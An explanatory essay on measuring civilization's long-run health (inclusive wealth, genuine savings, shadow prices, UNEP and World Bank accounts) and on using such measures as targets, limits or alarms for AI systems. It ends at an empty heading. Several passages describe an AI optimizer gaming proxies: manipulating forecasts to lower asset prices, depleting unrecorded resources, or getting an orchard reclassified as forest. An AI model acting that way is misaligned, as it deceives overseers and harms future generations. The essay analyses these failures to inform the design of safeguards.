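# Measuring the long-run health of civilization as a target or a check for AI

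## What long-run health means and how an AI could be tied to a measure of it

The long-run health of a civilization is, roughly, its capacity to go on providing good lives over many generations. Economists, ecologists and statisticians have tried for decades to measure it, mostly for governments. A newer idea is for developers or governments to give a powerful AI system such a measure as its goal, or to use the measure to restrict or stop the system when its actions endanger people's long-run prospects. The best-developed measures come from economics. Inclusive wealth is the total value of everything a society can draw on for future well-being, and genuine savings is the change in that total over a year.

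The question has become practical because AI agents now plan and carry out tasks on their own. They finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they often work in large teams. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). That November, AI leaders argued publicly about how much authority people should give AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. Mills also cited a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which sketched one possible economy in which AI systems distribute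 resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Whether an AI governs or only completes tasks, someone has to choose the measure it uses to rank its options. A system that plans a power grid, for example, doesn't govern anyone but still needs a measure for ranking plans.

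### Stocks, flows and kinds of capital

The number governments follow most closely is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a quarter or a year. GDP is a flow, a quantity measured over a period of time, whereas a stock is a quantity that exists at a given moment. If a household sells its furniture to pay for restaurant meals, it eats well while its stock of furniture shrinks, and someone who counted only the meals would think it was doing well.

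GDP has the same gap. When a country fells a forest, GDP counts the timber sales but doesn't subtract the lost trees. It doesn't subtract the wear on machines either, which is why it is called "gross". The Dasgupta Review of 2021, led by the economist Partha Dasgupta for the UK Treasury, estimated that between 1992 and 2014 the world's produced capital per person doubled and its human capital per person rose by about 13%, while its natural capital per person fell by nearly 40%. Over the same period, world GDP fell only in 2009.

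Capital, in this literature, is any stock that yields benefits over time. Roads, buildings and machines are produced capital. Education, skills and health are human capital, and forests, fisheries, minerals and a stable climate are natural capital. Economists and statisticians classify other kinds of capital in different ways. *Measuring the sustainability of well-being*, a chapter in the United Nations' global standard for national accounts, divides capital into economic, natural, human and social. Dasgupta (2011), in *Inclusive National Accounts*, adds knowledge, population, institutions and even the passage of time, because a small oil exporter grows richer by waiting if a foreign cartel keeps raising the price of oil.

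Institutions affect the value of a country's other assets. Dasgupta points out that where courts are corrupt, people cannot protect what they own, so the same farm or factory is worth less. An AI system could therefore lower a country's wealth by damaging its courts or the trust between its citizens, even if it damaged no physical property.

To add up such different things, economists give each asset a shadow price, which is how much one more unit of it would add to well-being over all future time, regardless of its market price. If *K*ᵢ is the stock of asset *i* and *P*ᵢ its shadow price, inclusive wealth is the sum of *P*ᵢ*K*ᵢ over all assets. Genuine savings is the sum of *P*ᵢΔ*K*ᵢ, where Δ*K*ᵢ is the year's change in each stock. In Dasgupta's example, a country invests 5 billion dollars in produced capital, human capital and research, but uses up 6 billion dollars' worth of natural capital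 in the same year. It ends the year 1 billion dollars poorer, though its GDP may well have grown. Economists have proved, under stated assumptions, that inclusive wealth rises and falls with the well-being of present and future generations.

Dasgupta accepts GDP for its original purpose. Economists designed it for a world where many people were out of work and resources lay idle, and it "served admirably" for judging short-run policy in that setting.

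### Five things one might want to measure

Inclusive wealth measures the means of future well-being. People who talk about the health of a civilization may have a different idea of it, and a civilization can do well by one definition and badly by another.

The most familiar of them is current well-being, which includes people's incomes, health, safety and satisfaction with their lives. Dasgupta notes that it can be high even when the prospects for the future are poor. *Counting What Counts* (2026), a report commissioned by the UN Secretary-General from the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, therefore separates current well-being from the capital that will support it later.

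The Group defines resilience as the capacity to absorb shocks, adapt to changing conditions and, where necessary, transform while preserving core functions. It concedes that resilience is "notoriously difficult to measure", and Dasgupta's example of a lake shows why. The water stays clear as long as phosphorus runs into the lake more slowly than it settles on the bottom. If the run-off exceeds that rate for long enough, the lake collapses into a murky, nutrient-rich state, usually at a point nobody knew in advance. A biologist who measured only the clarity of the water would record a healthy lake until very late.

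Survival is harder to measure because the record ends if civilization is destroyed. A civilization with a 0.5% risk of destruction each year has about a 39% chance of perishing within a century, yet its wealth accounts could show a gain every year until then. Dasgupta's 2011 exposition sets chance aside as a technical matter. Economists can build risk into the forecasts behind shadow prices, but then the accuracy of the wealth figure depends on the accuracy of the risk estimates.

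Long-run health may also include people's control over their own future. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science. People in such a world might still be rich, healthy and well protected against shocks, so whether they have lost something depends on whether control matters for its own sake. Amodei argued in the November dispute that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. A measure that values control only for the well-being it brings would allow that sacrifice if it increased well-being enough.

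### A forest felled to pay for schools

Suppose a government fells a forest, sells the timber and spends the proceeds on schools. At shadow prices, the country loses $100 million of forest and gains $120 million of human capital. Is the country living sustainably?

Weak sustainability requires that total wealth not fall, and by that test the answer is yes, because total wealth rose by 20 million. Dietz and Neumayer (2006), in *Weak and Strong Sustainability in the SEEA*, trace this view to growth models of the 1970s and to a rule that the economist John Hartwick derived from them. Under Hartwick's rule, a country that depletes a non-renewable resource should invest the proceeds in produced capital. Dietz and Neumayer argue that weak sustainability holds only if natural resources are superabundant, other capital can readily replace them, or technical progress raises the productivity of the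 remaining resources faster than people use them up.

Strong sustainability requires that natural capital, or its critical parts, not fall, whatever happens to other kinds of capital. In one version, the government may fell the forest if it creates natural capital of equal value elsewhere, for instance by planting new woodland. The other version protects particular assets in physical terms, so the decision depends on what the forest does. The government could fell a timber plantation, but not a forest that keeps floods off the farms downstream, however good the schools are. Dietz and Neumayer find substitution plausible for raw materials and almost certainly impossible for basic life support such as breathable air and a stable climate. They also think that neither strong nor weak sustainability can be refuted, since both depend on claims about the distant future.

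Dasgupta believes that critics of wealth accounting are wrong to think it assumes schools can replace forests. If a forest were close to a catastrophic threshold, its shadow price would be so high that no feasible number of schools could make up for losing more of it. This is correct in theory, and perfect prices would settle much of the dispute. But Dasgupta also writes that we will never get shadow prices "right", because they depend on forecasts of the economy's whole future. A physical floor is useful in practice because it still holds when the price is wrong, though it will sometimes forbid an exchange that would have left both present and future people better off.

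### Target, limit and alarm

Now put an AI system in charge of planning the country's public investment. Its operators could use a measure in any of three ways.

When the measure is a target, the operators reward the AI system for raising it. The system becomes an optimizer, meaning that it searches for the actions that score highest. (People and institutions can be optimizers too.) When the measure is a limit, it rules out some actions while the system pursues another goal. For example, a system working to provide cheap housing is barred from any plan that takes forest cover below a set area. When the measure is an alarm, a bad reading triggers human review and perhaps a halt. Limits and alarms are both checks, because the operators don't reward the system for raising the measure.

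Serving as a target is the most demanding use of a measure, because the measure has to rank every outcome against every other. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) discuss the formula economists use for such a ranking, the social welfare function, which scores each possible choice by how desirable it is for society. They see why it appeals to AI developers, who already train systems to maximize a score, but warn that a bad welfare function will do harm even when the people who impose it mean well. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that no general method, short of letting one person dictate, can turn many people's preferences into a complete and consistent ranking.

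People do often agree on part of a ranking. Korinek and Balwit observe that rights work this way, fixing certain entitlements and leaving the other choices open. Limits work the same way. Citizens who will never agree on how many schools a forest is worth may agree to keep the last forest above the reservoir. Strong sustainability comes close to being a method for writing limits because, as *Strong sustainability in the SEEA and the wider indicator landscape* (2025) explains, it requires naming the critical parts of natural capital and the level at which to preserve each.

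So a measure can suit one use and fail at another. Forest area makes a reasonable limit but an absurd target, because a system that maximized it would plant trees over farms and towns. The share of people who tell a survey that most people can be trusted might serve as an alarm, but as a target it would reward a persuasive system for teaching people to give the desired answer. Inclusive wealth is also better suited to an alarm than to a target. The United Nations chapter treats non-declining real wealth per person as a necessary condition of sustainability, so a fall is evidence of trouble, but a rise proves little.

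### Proxies and gaming

All these numbers are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what people care about. According to the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, GDP began as a gauge of economic activity and slowly became a proxy for the well-being of society. Gaming a proxy means raising it without raising what it was meant to stand for. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people use it as a target.

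This could happen to genuine savings. The World Bank's version, as Dietz and Neumayer describe it, counts current spending on education as an addition to human capital. An AI rewarded for raising that figure could fell the forest, pay for schools in which nobody learns anything, and report a gain. It would also have reason to look for assets that the accounts undervalue, such as a wetland. A ministry might leave the wetland alone out of habit or affection, but a system that searches thousands of plans for the highest score could choose to destroy it because the accounts would understate the loss.

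A proxy can also fail without any trickery. Korinek and Balwit imagine a developer who builds a recommendation system to maximize the time and attention users give a social network. Engagement does rise, but so does political polarization, which the developer never thought to include in the system's objective. Dasgupta describes a similar problem with governments and GDP. High GDP brings a country status and better terms of trade, so states compete to raise it and run down their natural capital in the process. For some cases, mathematicians have worked out how the damage grows as the optimizer gets stronger.

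Checks reduce this pressure but don't remove it. If the cheapest housing plan would breach the forest limit, the planning system still has an incentive to get someone to reclassify an orchard as forest.

### Five questions for any candidate

1. Does it track long-run well-being? Inclusive wealth has a theory behind it, but the published figures cover only some assets and use approximate prices, so their record has to speak for them.
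2. Does it report soon enough to act on? Statisticians publish GDP every quarter. For several of the indicators that the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposes, the average lag is two to four years, and a large team of AI agents can do a great deal in that time.
3. Is it hard to raise without real improvement? Spending on schools is easy to raise. What pupils can do ten years later is much harder to fake, though it fails on speed.
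4. Is it compiled by someone the optimizer cannot influence? The Group asks universities and civil society for separate analyses on subjects where governments may have a conflict of interest. It also recommends AI-assisted data processing, which is sensible for a statistical office and awkward if the same AI system is the one under review.
5. Does it register irreversible losses? Ecosystems differ from roads, Dasgupta writes, in that the damage is frequently permanent, a replacement is rarely possible, and collapse can come with little warning. In a sum of assets, a lost species and a worn-out bridge look the same if they carry the same price.

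How much each question matters depends on how the measure is used. A target has to do very well on the third question, because the optimizer will direct its effort there. An alarm can be crude if it is quick and independent. The fifth question matters most for a limit, because a limit is meant to stop an action before the loss occurs, and a statistic that arrives two years after the loss can only show when it happened.

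## Theory: why a change in wealth should signal future well-being

Economists treat genuine savings, which covers a single year, as evidence about all future years. They justify this with the theorem that, under certain assumptions, inclusive wealth rises and falls with the well-being of present and future generations. The proof takes only a few lines, and most of the difficulty is in the prices used to value wealth.

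### From future consumption to today's prices

Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues (2012), in *Sustainability and the measurement of wealth*, begin with utility, the well-being people get from what they consume in a given year. Consumption here includes leisure, health services and what nature provides free. Write *U*₀ for this year's utility, *U*₁ for next year's, and so on. Intergenerational well-being, *V*, is the sum of them all, with later years discounted:

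*V* = *U*₀ + *U*₁/(1 + *δ*) + *U*₂/(1 + *δ*)² + …

The rate *δ* sets how much less a later year counts. At 1%, the utility of people living a century from now counts for 37% as much as ours, and at 4% it counts for only 2%. (Arrow and colleagues work in continuous time, with an integral in place of the sum, but the reasoning is the same.)

Nobody can observe *V*, because nearly all of it lies in the future, so we have to connect it to things that exist today. Future consumption depends on the machines, skills, forests and minerals a society starts with, and on how it uses them. In *Intertemporal Welfare Economics in Imperfect Economies*, Dasgupta and Mäler (2001) use the term "resource allocation mechanism" for the relationship between a society's current stocks and the whole future course of its economy. Markets, property rights, taxes and government shape this relationship. Given this mechanism,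 each set of initial stocks leads to one forecast of consumption, and therefore to one value of *V*. This makes *V* a function of today's stocks, *K*₁, *K*₂ and so on, and of the date, *t*.

An asset's shadow price, the value of one more unit, is the slope of that function when every other stock stays the same: *P*ᵢ = ∂*V*/∂*K*ᵢ. Suppose a wetland saves the farms below it 5 a year in flood damage, forever. The wetland is worth 5/0.04 = 125 at a discount rate of 4% and 500 at 1%, even if its market price is zero. Arrow and colleagues point out that where people overuse a shared resource, an asset with a positive market price can have a negative shadow price. For example, one more boat on an overfished sea is worth something to its owner but may cost everyone else more.

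Now let a short time pass, during which each stock changes by a small amount Δ*K*ᵢ. Ordinary calculus gives the change in *V*:

Δ*V* = *P*₁Δ*K*₁ + *P*₂Δ*K*₂ + … + (∂*V*/∂*t*)Δ*t*

The price terms add up to genuine savings. The last term, the value of the passage of time, covers changes that nobody in the country invested in, such as inventions that arrive free from abroad. Economists often treat time as another asset, of which every country gains one unit a year. Without such outside changes, the term is zero, and *V* rises exactly when genuine savings is positive.

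The proof is this short because economists define a stock's shadow price as the effect of one more unit of it on *V*. Knowing the right price of a forest therefore requires knowing what the forest will do for people over the whole future. As Dasgupta (2008) writes in *The Welfare Economic Theory of Green National Accounts*, "Shadow prices do an awful lot of work for us". A statistician who has the prices can multiply each one by the change in its stock and add up the results, without calculating *V* itself.

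### A household that spends too much

A household with wealth of 1,000 that earns 4% a year can spend 40 a year forever. In 1933 the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl defined income this way, as the most one can consume without reducing one's wealth.

Suppose the household spends 60. Its genuine savings are 40 − 60 = −20, and its wealth drops to 980. If it then keeps its wealth constant, it can spend 4% of 980, or 39.2 a year. Its consumption next year therefore changes by 39.2 − 60 = −20.8. Discounted by one year, that change is −20.8/1.04 = −20, which equals this year's genuine savings.

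McGrath, McLaughlin and Hanley (2025) give the general form of this result in *Saving or Investing for the Future*. With complete accounts and correct prices, genuine savings equals the present value of all future changes in consumption. This also holds if the household never cuts its spending. At 60 a year, its money lasts 28 years, and then its consumption falls to almost nothing. Discounted over 28 years, that fall of 60 also has a present value of about 20.

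Genuine savings therefore measures the discounted size of the coming changes but doesn't show when they will happen. A reading of −20 is consistent with either a moderate cut next year or destitution in 28 years. Anyone using the figure as a warning would need other information to know which to expect.

### How economists arrived at wealth

Economists first tried to measure long-run welfare using flows. In 1976 Martin Weitzman studied one of these, net national product, which is output minus the capital worn out or used up. He found that in an economy run to maximize the present value of consumption, net product equals the constant level of consumption that would be worth as much as the actual future stream. The household, for example, consumes 60 and loses 20 of capital, so its net product is 40. Consuming 40 a year forever would be worth exactly its wealth of 1,000.

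Many economists took this to mean that a "green" net product, corrected for natural resources, would measure welfare. Brekke's *Net National Product as a Welfare Indicator* (1991) showed that the result holds only if economic policy doesn't change, there is no technical progress, and utility is linear, which means that an extra dollar adds as much to a rich person's well-being as to a poor person's.

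John Hartwick's rule of 1977 addresses how a society that depends on an exhaustible resource can keep its consumption from falling. Hartwick assumed that production needs both the resource and produced capital, that more of one can make up for less of the other, and that the owners extract the resource efficiently. Under these assumptions, if the society invests all the profits from extraction in produced capital, its genuine savings are zero and its consumption stays constant forever.

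Asheim, Buchholz and Withagen (2002) argue in *The Hartwick Rule* that the rule does not indicate sustainability. *Genuine Savings and Sustainability* (2015), a review of this literature, explains that a society has to follow the rule at every date, not just in a single year. A country that follows it for twenty years may hold its consumption constant over that time at a level it cannot keep up afterwards.

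In 1993, David Pearce and Giles Atkinson turned the idea into a test for real countries by adding up the changes in a country's different kinds of capital and treating a negative total as a sign of unsustainable development. *Empirical testing of genuine savings as an indicator of weak sustainability* (Oxley, Hanley and colleagues, 2014) describes this as an intuition, and Dasgupta notes that it came without a proof. Kirk Hamilton and Michael Clemens supplied a proof in 1999 for an economy already doing as well as it can.

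Dasgupta and Mäler (2000), in *Net national product, wealth, and social well-being*, extended the argument to economies that, like real ones, are not run well, and concluded that comparisons of welfare should be comparisons of wealth. Their later paper allows for an economy "riddled with economic distortions and inequities". The theorem still holds there because it requires only a forecast of what the economy will do, whether good or bad. But measurement is harder, because shadow prices equal market prices only in a perfectly run market economy with the right taxes. In any other economy, a statistician can't look them up and has to work them out from the forecast.

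The result also does not depend entirely on discounting. Asheim and Buchholz (2002) found in *A General Approach to Welfare Measurement through National Income Accounting* that positive net investment indicates an improvement in welfare under a wider range of criteria, including maximin, which judges a path by how its worst-off generation fares.

### Why a positive figure proves less than a negative one

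*V* can rise even if some future generations will be worse off than people are today. Suppose a country's consumption goes from 100 to 110 next year, stays there for decades, and drops to 50 in year 60. At a 4% discount rate, the rise of 10 has a present value of 9.6 and the later fall of 60 has a present value of 5.7. Genuine savings today is therefore +3.9, although people in year 60 will consume half as much as people do now.

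This country could at least have avoided the fall by saving more. But the economist Geir Asheim showed in 1994 that a country can have positive genuine savings even when its standard of living is already higher than any it could maintain forever, so some fall is unavoidable.

A negative figure is better evidence. In *One-sided sustainability tests with amenities, and changes in technology, trade and population*, Pezzey shows that if an economy maximizes present value at a constant discount rate, and its genuine savings, including the value of time, are zero or negative, then its current well-being is unsustainable. This year's utility plus genuine savings equals the constant level of utility that would have the same present value as the economy's best plan. (For the household, measured in money, this is 60 − 20 = 40.) If genuine savings are negative, today's utility is above that constant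 level. Keeping up today's utility forever would then be better than the best plan, which is impossible.

The argument doesn't work in reverse, so positive genuine savings don't show that today's utility is sustainable. They do imply that today's utility is below the constant level, but that level is a kind of average over the best plan, and the economy may be unable to deliver it every year. An economy that depends on oil might reach its high present value through some decades of very high utility followed by centuries of low utility. Today's utility could then be below the average and still above anything the economy could sustain.

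According to Pezzey, as reported by Oxley and colleagues, part of the problem is that the usual prices don't reflect any requirement to be sustainable. A planner who is content to let distant generations live poorly tends to put a lower price on oil than one who has to leave enough for them.

Even negative net investment proves that an economy is unsustainable only under Pezzey's conditions. Asheim and colleagues constructed simple economies in which net investment is negative but people could still maintain their current utility. *The relationship between welfare measures and indicators of sustainable development* (Asheim 2008) concludes that an improvement in welfare is not sufficient for sustainability and is necessary only in special cases.

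Dasgupta and Mäler avoid the difficulty by defining development as sustainable at a given moment if *V* is not falling at that moment. Asheim acknowledges in *Indicators of welfare improvement and sustainability*, a contribution to a Norwegian government report, that non-negative genuine savings is an exact indicator of sustainability in that sense. Arrow and colleagues adopt the same definition but point out that an economy can pass this test for years and still be unable to keep passing it, because resources are too scarce or because other assets cannot replace them.

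The definition is reasonable for a finance ministry that repeats the calculation every year and can change course, but riskier for an AI system rewarded for raising *V*. At a discount rate of 4%, a gain of one unit of utility today outweighs a loss of 49 units a century from now, so the system would accept that trade. The requirement that no later generation be worse off than the present one has to be a separate limit, because a higher *V* doesn't guarantee it.

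### Population growth and wealth dilution

If a country's wealth is 1,000 and its population grows by 2% a year, it has to add 20 to its wealth each year to keep wealth per person constant. If its genuine savings are only 10, total wealth rises but wealth per person falls. Economists call this wealth dilution and correct for it by subtracting the population growth rate times total wealth, which here gives 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10. The correction requires an estimate of the country's total wealth, whereas the uncorrected figure requires only the year's changes in wealth.

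Whether this is the right correction depends partly on ethics. One could add up each generation's average utility, but the economist James Meade objected that this gives people less weight merely because they belong to a larger generation. Adding up everyone's utility instead requires deciding how bad a life must be before it adds nothing to the total. Arrow and colleagues avoid that decision by averaging utility over everyone, present and future, and giving later people less weight.

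Under their formula, wealth per person is the correct test if population changes at a constant rate and how the economy works depends only on amounts per person. Arrow and colleagues call the second condition "very strong". For example, a vaccine formula serves two hundred million people as well as one hundred million, so population growth doesn't dilute it, and a fishery doesn't produce more fish because more people live beside it. Dasgupta calls both conditions "empirically unacceptable", and wrote in 2008 that nobody had any idea how large the resulting error was.

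The choice between total wealth and wealth per person matters greatly if a system optimizes for the measure. A system rewarded for wealth per person could raise its score by discouraging births, while one rewarded for total wealth could do so by increasing the population, even if each person had less.

### Large changes at small-change prices

A shadow price is a slope, so it gives the value of a small change but can misstate the value of a large one. Suppose a country has 100 units of forest, and that a forest of *N* units contributes 100 × ln(*N*) to *V*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each unit matters more as the forest shrinks. At 100 units, the shadow price is 1. Felling one unit lowers *V* by 1.005, close to the price. Felling 90 units lowers *V* by about 230, but their value at the shadow price is only 90. A planner who used that price and exchanged the 90 units for schools worth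 120 would record a gain of 30, when *V* had actually fallen by about 110.

Using new prices after the felling doesn't correct the account by itself. With 10 units left, the slope is 10, so the remaining forest is worth 10 × 10 = 100, the same as the whole forest was worth before. A statistician who valued each year's forest at that year's price would find no loss. Arrow and colleagues give the proper method, which is to subtract capital gains, the part of an asset's value that comes from a higher price on whatever is left. This requires the price at every point between 100 units and 10, because the method in effect divides one large change into many small ones and sets a new price after each.

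Governments can often ignore this, because a road or a school is small compared with the national economy. Dasgupta writes that shadow prices "alone would not do" for a project that is not small, and the evaluator has to estimate its benefits and costs over the whole range of the change.

A powerful optimizer is much more likely to make large changes. A system that plans all of a country's public investment can change its forests, cities and schools within a few years. A large team of AI agents could have the same effect even if no single agent made a large change. If ninety agents each cut down one unit of forest at last year's price, each trade may look profitable, but together they cause a loss of 230. Operators would have to reprice the forest as the agents cut it down, or limit the total they could cut.

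Very large changes can also carry an economy past a point where *V* has no well-defined slope, such as the edge of an ecological collapse. Dasgupta argues that such points are rare, so an economy would be at one only by "fluke". If so, a small change is unlikely to cross such a point, but a large change could cross one even if the economy starts far from it.

### Missing assets

The theorem also requires what McGrath and colleagues call "complete accounting", which means the accounts must include every asset at the correct price. If the assets statisticians count gain 15 in value in a year and an aquifer they don't count loses 25, the published change in wealth is +15 but the true change is −10.

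Leaving an asset out of the accounts can also distort the term for the passage of time. Economists estimate much of that term from total factor productivity, the part of output growth left over after accounting for growth in capital and labour. Arrow and colleagues add its growth rate to the growth rate of wealth. But if farms produce more by pumping more water, and nobody records the water, the accounts omit the depletion of the aquifer and count the extra harvest as technical progress. Dasgupta cites work by Tzouvelekas and colleagues showing that true productivity growth may be zero where the estimate is positive.

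An optimizer rewarded for genuine savings plus productivity growth could therefore use up an unrecorded resource without lowering its score, and also get credit for the resulting output.

### Whoever makes the forecast sets the prices

Every shadow price depends on a forecast. The wetland was worth 125 because it would prevent 5 of flood damage a year for ever. If an engineer now forecasts that a cheap flood barrier will make the wetland redundant in ten years, its value falls to about 41, the present value of ten years of protection. The wetland has not changed, but accepting a developer's offer of 60 for it would now be a gain instead of a loss.

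Forecasts have already caused this problem in practice. Arrow and colleagues criticize the World Bank for estimating total wealth from a forecast in which consumption grows at a constant rate, a method they write "begs the question of sustainability". Because the method assumes that growth will continue, a country that is running down its resources could appear to be growing wealthier.

Uncertainty makes the forecast harder still. Dasgupta discusses a 2008 result by Marsili that when an economy's productivity fluctuates randomly from moment to moment, expected well-being depends on an extra, negative term that the change in wealth leaves out. Dasgupta replies that the shadow prices in yearly accounts can include this risk. Wealth then remains the right measure, but whoever sets the prices has to forecast the range of possible futures as well as the likely one.

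With a powerful AI system in the economy, the forecast has to include what the system itself will do. Its future actions are part of the resource allocation mechanism, so they help determine every price used to judge its present actions. If the system also supplies the forecast, it can lower the price of almost any asset by predicting that it will soon invent a substitute. Even an honest system would price the asset too low if it were overconfident, and the asset would be gone before anyone could test the prediction.

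Having an independent office make the forecast removes the conflict of interest, but the office would have to predict the inventions of a system that may be more capable than its own staff. A more cautious rule would be to approve the sale of an irreplaceable asset only if the sale also raises wealth under a forecast in which the promised substitute never arrives. Under that rule, the developer would have to offer more than 125 for the wetland.

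## National accounts: how wealth is measured and why published figures disagree

Statisticians use market prices, records of past investment and rough estimates of damage in place of true shadow prices. They combine these in one of two ways. The top-down method starts from a country's saving and adjusts it to approximate the year's change in wealth. The bottom-up method values each stock separately, adds up the values, and compares one year's total with another's.

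### From saving to genuine savings

The World Bank's top-down formula is:

genuine savings = gross saving − depreciation − resource depletion − pollution damage + education spending

If a country has a national income of $100 billion and its households and government consume $78 billion, its gross saving is $22 billion. Its machines, roads and buildings lose $12 billion in value through wear. The country also uses up oil worth $9 billion, causes $2 billion of pollution damage and spends $4 billion on education. Its genuine savings are therefore 22 − 12 − 9 − 2 + 4 = $3 billion, or 3% of national income. Subtracting only depreciation would put its saving at 10%.

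The figure for oil is a resource rent, which is the market value of what the country extracts minus the cost of extracting it. If the country extracts 150 million barrels that sell for 80 dollars each and cost 20 dollars each to pump, the rent is 9 billion dollars. The World Bank makes this calculation for oil, gas, coal, ten metals and minerals, and timber. If the oil price fell to 50 dollars, the recorded depletion would halve to 4.5 billion dollars, even though the country had extracted the same amount of oil.

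Education is added because national accountants treat teachers' salaries as consumption. Most of the 4 billion is therefore already in the 78 billion, and adding it back reclassifies it as investment.

The top-down method leaves out some things that the bottom-up method includes, such as discoveries of natural resources. Suppose geologists in the same country discover oil worth 9 billion dollars. The top-down formula would still give a gain of 3 billion for the year, but a statistician who values the oil reserves directly would put the gain at 12 billion. If the country's total wealth is 600 billion and its population grows by 2%, wealth dilution cancels out the whole 12 billion. So the same year could show a gain of 3 billion, a gain of 12 billion, or no gain per person, even if every calculation is correct.

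The World Bank has published genuine savings since 1997, but in 2021 it said it preferred the change in total wealth per person. McGrath and colleagues regret this switch, because genuine savings requires less data and is available sooner. Researchers have calculated it for Britain back to the mid-eighteenth century, whereas the international wealth accounts start in the 1990s. McGrath and colleagues would keep both measures, with a full count of wealth every five or ten years and genuine savings in between, much as statisticians use records of births and deaths to update a census. This arrangement would also suit an alarm, which needs frequent readings and occasional checks that they are right.

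### Counting the stocks

Two international bodies, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and the World Bank, publish bottom-up wealth accounts for most of the world. Their latest results are in UNEP's *Inclusive Wealth Report 2023* (2023) and the World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations* (2024). The two accounts differ on whether global wealth per person has grown.

| | UNEP | World Bank |
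|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 163 countries, 1990–2019 | 151 countries, 1995–2020 |
| Total wealth per person | down 5% | up 21% |
| Produced capital per person | up more than 90% | up 47% |
| Natural capital per person | down more than 50% | renewable down more than 20%, non-renewable down 2.5% |
| Natural capital's share of wealth | about 18% | about 8% |
| Human capital's share of wealth | well over half | 60% |

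Natural capital accounts for much of the difference. UNEP gives it more than twice the weight that the World Bank does and finds that it fell much more steeply. If UNEP used the same prices throughout, natural capital must have made up about 37% of the world's wealth in 1990, so a large loss of it would reduce the total substantially. In the World Bank's accounts, the growth of produced capital far exceeds the loss of natural capital.

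UNEP's headline figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. It reports that total wealth rose by 49% while population grew from 5.3 to 7.7 billion, or about 45%. This implies that wealth per person rose by roughly 2.5%, but UNEP reports a 5% fall. The two results may include different adjustments or cover different countries. An operator using a fall in wealth per person as an alarm would need to know which result to believe.

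The World Bank and UNEP both value produced capital by adding up past investment and subtracting depreciation. They differ more over natural capital. *Challenges of wealth-based sustainability metrics* (McLaughlin, Ducoing and Hanley, 2024) compared earlier editions of the two accounts and found that they counted much the same natural assets but priced them differently. The World Bank valued an oil field at its expected future earnings, discounted to the present. UNEP multiplied the quantity of oil by a fixed price, the average rent over the whole period.

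Suppose a country has 100 barrels of oil and pumps 10 of them, while the rent on a barrel rises from $20 to $40. At each year's rent, the value of its oil rises from $2,000 to $3,600. At a fixed rent of $30, it falls from $3,000 to $2,700. The first calculation shows what the country could get for its oil, and the second shows how much oil it has used up.

The World Bank has since moved closer to the second approach. In the 2024 edition it measures the growth of each physical stock, such as barrels of oil, hectares of forest or numbers of workers, and weights it by that asset's share in total wealth at current prices:

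growth in wealth ≈ *s*₁ × growth in *K*₁ + *s*₂ × growth in *K*₂ + …

Here *s*₁ is the first asset's share, averaged over the two years the statistician is comparing. (The exact version, called a Törnqvist index, uses logarithms.) A higher oil price no longer counts as growth in itself, though it gives oil more weight.

The shares matter a great deal if a system optimizes for the total. Renewable natural capital, which includes farmland, forests and fish, makes up 6% of the World Bank's total. In the accounts, a rise of about 1.1% in human capital would offset the loss of a tenth of the world's renewable natural capital. The Bank says on its web page *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2024* that its method implicitly assumes that assets are highly substitutable, and that this assumption is unlikely to hold as nature becomes scarcer. It has experimented with adjustments for scarcity, which would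 substantially increase nature's share, but hasn't yet put them into the main accounts.

The Bank's prices also differ from the shadow prices that the theory requires. It uses market prices where it can, and these reflect present policies and any market failures. It therefore values a coal deposit at the profit its owner can expect, even if burning the coal would do more harm than good. UNEP also relies on market prices for most assets. McLaughlin and colleagues quote the economist Sjak Smulders, who called this the "Achilles heel" of the whole approach.

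### What a person is worth in the accounts

Human capital is the largest item in both accounts, and the hardest to value. The World Bank estimates what today's workers will earn over the rest of their working lives and discounts those earnings to their present value. The human capital of a worker who will earn 30,000 dollars a year for 30 more years is worth about 519,000 dollars at a discount rate of 4%. In the 2024 edition, the Bank stopped assuming that wages would grow, to bring its valuations closer to international accounting standards.

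Under this method a person's value depends on being paid. Women account for 37% of the world's human capital in the World Bank's figures, and for 15% in South Asia, where far fewer women than men have paid jobs. Someone who leaves a job to care for a sick parent drops out of the total, however valuable the care is. An AI system rewarded for raising wealth per person could increase its reward by pushing such people back into paid work.

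The method could also give odd results if AI systems replaced many workers. Expected earnings would fall, and so would measured human capital, even if the people affected lived just as well on other income. An alarm based on these accounts might be triggered by an apparent collapse in wealth when the real change was in who or what earned the income. The alarm might still be worth investigating, since people who lose their wages may also lose bargaining power.

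Genuine savings avoids forecasting wages by counting education spending instead, whether or not pupils learn anything. The formula leaves out experience gained at work and makes no deduction when skilled people retire or die. If a country trains a nurse who then emigrates, its accounts record the cost of the training as a gain but don't subtract anything for the loss of the nurse. Hamilton and Clemens, who developed the World Bank's measure, defended education spending as a cautious, lower-bound estimate.

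UNEP estimates the value of the returns to education. For its 2023 report, it switched from the average years people have spent in school to the years they can expect to spend there, and it added health.

In their 2012 study of the United States, China, Brazil, India and Venezuela, Arrow and colleagues counted longer life as a form of capital. They valued it by what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. Health capital was so large relative to the other kinds that its growth had a decisive influence on whether wealth per person grew. If health made up 90% of a country's wealth, a 1% rise in health capital would outweigh the loss of 8% of everything else, including its forests, factories and schools.

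This isn't obviously wrong, because most people would give up a great deal of property to live longer. But it makes a total that includes health a very poor measure of the rest of the economy, so an AI system that extended people's lives could run down most other assets and still report progress. Operators who cared about the other assets would have to track them separately.

### Qatar's two results

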